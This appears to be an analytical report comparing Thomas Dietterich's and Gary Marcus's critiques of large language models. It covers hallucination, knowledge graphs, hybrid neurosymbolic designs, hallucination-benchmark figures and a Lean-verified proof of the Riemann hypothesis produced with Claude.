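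But Dietterich wasn't trying to get rid of the word. In another passage quoted by Clark, he called on researchers to measure objectively how their systems "do and do not understand their users", as well as their goals and the wider world. As in his December 2018 thread, he treated understanding as something a system can have in some respects and lack in others.

Marcus sometimes talked this way too. In his Nautilus essay he wrote that a system like Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "can understand a simple request" such as turning on the lights, though it was a long way from holding a meaningful conversation. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that a system must have robust concepts before anyone says it understands, since Alexa presumably had no deep grasp of what a light is. Marcus seems to have objected less to the word when the writer stated the system's limits right after it.

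Clark thought the tension between engineers and people with more philosophical questions was productive but sometimes led to sideshows. That's a bit too dismissive of the dispute over "understand". As Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out in *Machine understanding*, people use evidence about what machines understand to make claims about how safe those machines are. If a hospital buys a system because it "understands" X-rays, it matters a lot whether that means scoring well on familiar images or coping with a new scanner.

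A plain description of what a system can do is often enough to correct hype. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts Marcus's objection that a conventional algorithm, rather than deep learning, had computed the solution. Others answered that the robot could have learned that part with more training. The problem with the headline version is clear without a theory of understanding, because the hand had learned to handle the cube, which is hard, but the algorithm had computed the moves.

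By the end of 2019, both men had repeatedly called for less hype. Marcus complained in Nautilus about Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, for suggesting in 2016 that AI could soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Dietterich wrote that "We must suppress the hype surrounding new advances", and talked on the podcast about the "hype engine" that starts up around even minor results. Marcus mostly blamed leading researchers for advertising strengths and leaving out known weaknesses. Dietterich thought critics could also make the opposite mistake, by dismissing real progress.

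## Language models: shared doubts, different remedies

By 2023 Dietterich and Marcus were both criticizing large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. LLMs such as GPT-4 could hold a conversation, summarize a report and write working code, but they also hallucinated, presenting false statements as fact. There is no sign of a direct exchange between the two men from 2020 on, so any comparison has to rely on what each told other people.

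### Dietterich's diagnosis

Dietterich laid out his case in a talk, *What’s wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead* (2023), and updated it the following year. In his slides for the later version, *What’s Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024), he first praised LLMs as "our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system", then went through their flaws. LLMs contradict themselves and plan badly, and nobody can easily trace an answer to its source documents. Facts are stored in the network's weights, so changing even a single fact is hard.

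He argued that most of this happens because an LLM is a "probabilistic model" of a knowledge base, not a knowledge base itself. His example was a small database of business leaders.

| Name | State |
|---|---|
| Phil Knight | Oregon |
| Mark Zuckerberg | California |
| Sundar Pichai | California |
| Marc Benioff | California |

Suppose someone asks which state Karen Lynch works in. The right answer is Rhode Island, but the database has no row for her, so it returns "unknown". A statistical model of the database has learned that three of the four people in it work in California, so it gives California a probability of 75% and Oregon 25%.

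The statistical model gives a sensible estimate of what another row might look like, which helps catch typing errors, such as an age of 2023, but it can't be used to look up where Lynch works. Dietterich also cited a 2023 study by Tom McCoy and colleagues, who found that LLMs do worse when the true answer is unusual and tend to substitute something more probable, which he called "auto-correcting the world".

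Companies were already spending heavily on these problems, but Dietterich thought they were mostly working around them. One popular fix, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of documents and gives the LLM the relevant passages before it answers. This reduces hallucination, and people can update the documents without retraining the model. But he cited a 2023 evaluation of four AI search tools in which the retrieved documents didn't fully support 48.5% of the generated sentences. Another fix trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Dietterich said this made offensive output rarer but badly damaged calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

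### Taking the facts out of the network

Dietterich proposed instead to separate skill with language from knowledge of the world. He would keep the facts in a knowledge graph, a store of links between named things. In his example, KTNV-TV, a Las Vegas television station, has one link to its owner, the E. W. Scripps Company, and another to the network ABC.

If a user asked who owns the station, the LLM would turn the question into a query, the graph would return the company's name, and the LLM would put it into a sentence. If Scripps sold the station, somebody would only need to change a link. If the graph had no link for the owner, it could return "unknown", like the database in the Lynch example.

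Other modules would handle planning, formal reasoning, memory of past events and self-monitoring. A "situation model" would track the beliefs and goals of both the user and the system. The system would update this model after every remark, then plan a reply and fetch the facts it needed. Dietterich wanted to train the language part end to end to work with the graph, so this was still a machine learning project. He pointed to NELL, a program that extracted facts from the web between 2010 and 2018, and said it was time to try again with LLMs.

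In *What's wrong with Large Language Models*, an abstract for the talk, Dietterich said he believed the alternative could address all of the shortcomings, but his 2024 slides mark planning failures and non-linguistic knowledge as "unaddressed". He also admitted that a knowledge graph assumes one coherent, true account of the world, when people disagree and the evidence may not settle their disagreements.

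Dietterich listed "no hallucinations" among the benefits, which seems too strong. The LLM could still send the wrong query or garble the result. He had himself warned that what a network learned in training can interfere with its use of the documents it retrieves, and the same could happen with a graph. If LLMs also build the graph, it will include some of their mistakes as facts.

### Marcus's diagnosis

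Marcus published his best-known attack, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. His main target was scaling, which means improving networks by giving them more data and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models improved steadily as they grew. Marcus replied that they had measured how well networks predict words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that the trend might not last. He thought deep learning was at its best "where stakes are low and perfect results optional". He reviewed the essay claim by claim in *Two years later*, a 2024 report card.

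In the report card he marked nearly everything "still true". He was judging his own claims, though, and some could hardly have turned out false, such as the claim that few fields have seen as much hype as AI. He marked several others "pending/still true", which counts them as correct before the outcome is known. But he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" and said he would soften the title slightly. His central claim, that scaling by itself hadn't produced trustworthy systems, was a fair description of 2024.

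Marcus's explanation of hallucination is close to Dietterich's. Both think that LLMs reconstruct plausible text instead of looking facts up. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* discusses an LLM's claim that Marcus owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspected that the system had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. This mistake is stranger than putting Lynch in California, because very few professors keep chickens, and the overall frequency of chickens can't explain it. A system that consulted a reliable record of Marcus's pets would still have avoided it.

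LLMs kept getting better at the examples critics had published, and people asked Marcus why he hadn't changed his mind. The news site Mind Matters quotes his answer from December 2024. He said newer models could handle the particular questions he and Ernest Davis had listed as GPT-3 failures in 2020, which were "presumably in the training set". He said this didn't mean anyone had robustly solved the underlying kinds of problem, such as reasoning about causes or physical objects.

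That standard is reasonable only if critics keep testing with new questions. Otherwise they can dismiss every success as memorization, and the claim becomes impossible to refute.

### Did the field build what Marcus asked for?

Marcus has often complained that people misread him. traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning* reproduces, without a date, his reply to someone who had accused him of being wrong about deep learning for a decade. Marcus answered that since 2018 he had said deep learning would need help from neurosymbolic AI, another name for hybrid systems. He wrote that this was "EXACTLY what happened" and called Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, an "absolute vindication".

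Marcus is right that his 2018 paper proposed hybrids. The claim of vindication is harder to assess. A coding agent is an LLM working in a loop with ordinary software. It reads files, writes a change and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. The software that runs the tests follows explicit rules, so it is symbolic in Marcus's sense, and the agent would be much less reliable without it.

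But in 2018 Marcus had proposed that the network handle perception and the symbolic part handle inference and abstraction. In a coding agent, the network does much of the inference, such as working out why a test failed and deciding what to try next. The field did build hybrids, and Marcus deserves credit for asking for them when they were less popular. However, they don't divide the work the way he proposed, and they rely on networks for some of the things he thought networks did worst.

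Dietterich had classified the same sort of tools differently. His 2024 slides put calls to outside software under "current efforts", before the part on what people should be doing instead. The same heading covers an experiment with VAL, a program that checks plans. An LLM proposed a plan, VAL checked it, and the researchers fed the errors it found back to the LLM. Dietterich reported a big improvement on 50 problems that the LLM had previously failed.

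He objected to leaving the facts inside the LLM and adding tools around it, not to the checking itself. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence After ChatGTP* (2025), a second-hand summary of a talk he gave at Johns Hopkins, lists the ability to plug in "verifiable planners or proof checkers" as an advantage of his modular design.

| | Dietterich | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | Language skills, plus facts it extracts from text | Perception and pattern recognition |
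| What is explicit | A knowledge graph, a planner and a formal reasoner | Rules over variables, code interpreters and other tools |
| Where the facts are | In the graph, outside the language network | In symbolic stores, including documents the system retrieves |
| How the system checks answers | Traces them to sources, or passes them to a plan or proof checker | Runs code, or uses formal verification where it can |

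These designs overlap a lot. In January 2018 Dietterich stressed how far neural translation surpassed symbolic AI, but by 2024 he was proposing a graph of facts, a planner and a formal reasoner, all of which symbolic AI researchers had worked on for decades. He never uses the word "neurosymbolic" in his slides, but Marcus could plausibly have presented the same diagram.

But Dietterich worries most about missing or outdated facts, while Marcus worries most about networks failing to apply rules to new cases. A knowledge graph would help with the Karen Lynch example, but it wouldn't teach a network to copy odd numbers after training on even ones. Dietterich acknowledged that general rules are hard to express as links in a graph. A rule for copying any number, in turn, wouldn't supply facts such as who works in Rhode Island.

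### How often current models guess

Both men doubted that anyone could simply trust an LLM's answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures one part of this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. At its launch, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model can answer or decline. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as:

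hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are false.

That figure is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last two columns convert the rates into rough numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, where the published scores allow.

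| Model | Hallucination rate | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 |

The numbers for Claude Opus 5.5 are estimates. The benchmark's net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and Opus scored 48. It gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right. If it got *x* right out of 100, then *x* − (100 − *x*)/2 = 48, so *x* is about 65.

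Opus gave more correct answers than Argon but also about eight times as many false ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Opus is probably the better choice for someone preparing for a pub quiz, but someone checking a drug dose might prefer Argon, which declines to answer more often.

*Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, helps explain the gap. It agrees that statistical pressure in training produces some false statements, but attributes their persistence to how people grade models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should leave a blank.

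Argon's 4% rate is a problem for both diagnoses. Argon is also an LLM, yet it seldom does what Dietterich's statistical model did with Karen Lynch. Apparently a network can learn to hold back when it doesn't know, without anyone moving its facts into a graph. Dietterich and Marcus's broader doubt still looks justified. Better models don't automatically guess less. The rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for the more capable Carbon, and from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Holding back also doesn't supply the missing fact or make facts easier to update.

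### The hat and the Riemann hypothesis

In some fields a model can make any number of guesses, because something else catches the mistakes. Mathematics is the clearest case, and it was also part of a challenge Marcus issued on November 24, 2018. The challenge, which The Next Web reproduces in full, was "Show me the deep net that can invent math and astronomy", and Marcus promised to eat his hat or make a large donation to charity if someone did.

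Almost exactly eight years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, and published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and results it has already accepted. If Claude had hallucinated a theorem along the way, the check would have failed. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the organizations behind Lean and its library confirmed the proof the next day.

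Two days after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He didn't mention the hat. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI couldn't have done it alone. He also stressed that the proof depended on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built up over years. (He repeated Alpöge's claim that the proof would fill 250,000 pages. Alpöge admitted the day after that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.)

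Human guidance matters to the bet because Marcus had asked for a deep net, not one working with a mathematician. The guidance gives less support to Marcus's larger theory, because it came from a person, Alpöge, rather than a symbolic component. Alpöge also gave more of the credit to Claude than to himself, according to Singal (2026) in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*.

Marcus has a better argument in Lean, the symbolic system that checked the steps a neural network proposed. That combination is a hybrid by any definition. Without the checker, there would have been little reason to believe 60,000 pages from an LLM.

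The argument for Dietterich's side is this report's analysis, not something he has said. Lean had existed for more than a decade without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It can reject a bad argument, but a person or another system has to come up with a good one, and this time a neural network did much of that work. This result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's 2018 claim that deep learning was poor at open-ended inference. The setup also resembles Dietterich's modular design, with Claude as the language module, Mathlib as the store of facts and Lean as the formal reasoner. It helps that mathematicians rarely disagree about which facts belong in the store.

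Marcus's challenge also used the word "invent", and proving a conjecture from 1859 isn't the same as inventing mathematics. Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, though two days was hardly long enough for anyone to find out. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who said AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts. Marcus at least included "invent" in his challenge from the start, along with astronomy, so on a literal reading he hasn't lost. But most people in 2018 would have understood him to mean that deep networks were nowhere near serious mathematics, and on that reading he has lost and should donate to charity.

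Marcus's bigger point was that the result might not carry over to other fields. He compared it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little else. The comparison is a bit unfair to Claude, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also powers the coding agent that Marcus calls his vindication. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus agrees that testing made the difference but thinks it is hard to do outside mathematics. Programmers can test a lot of software by running it, but a doctor choosing a treatment or a lawyer negotiating a contract has nothing like Lean to check the answer first.
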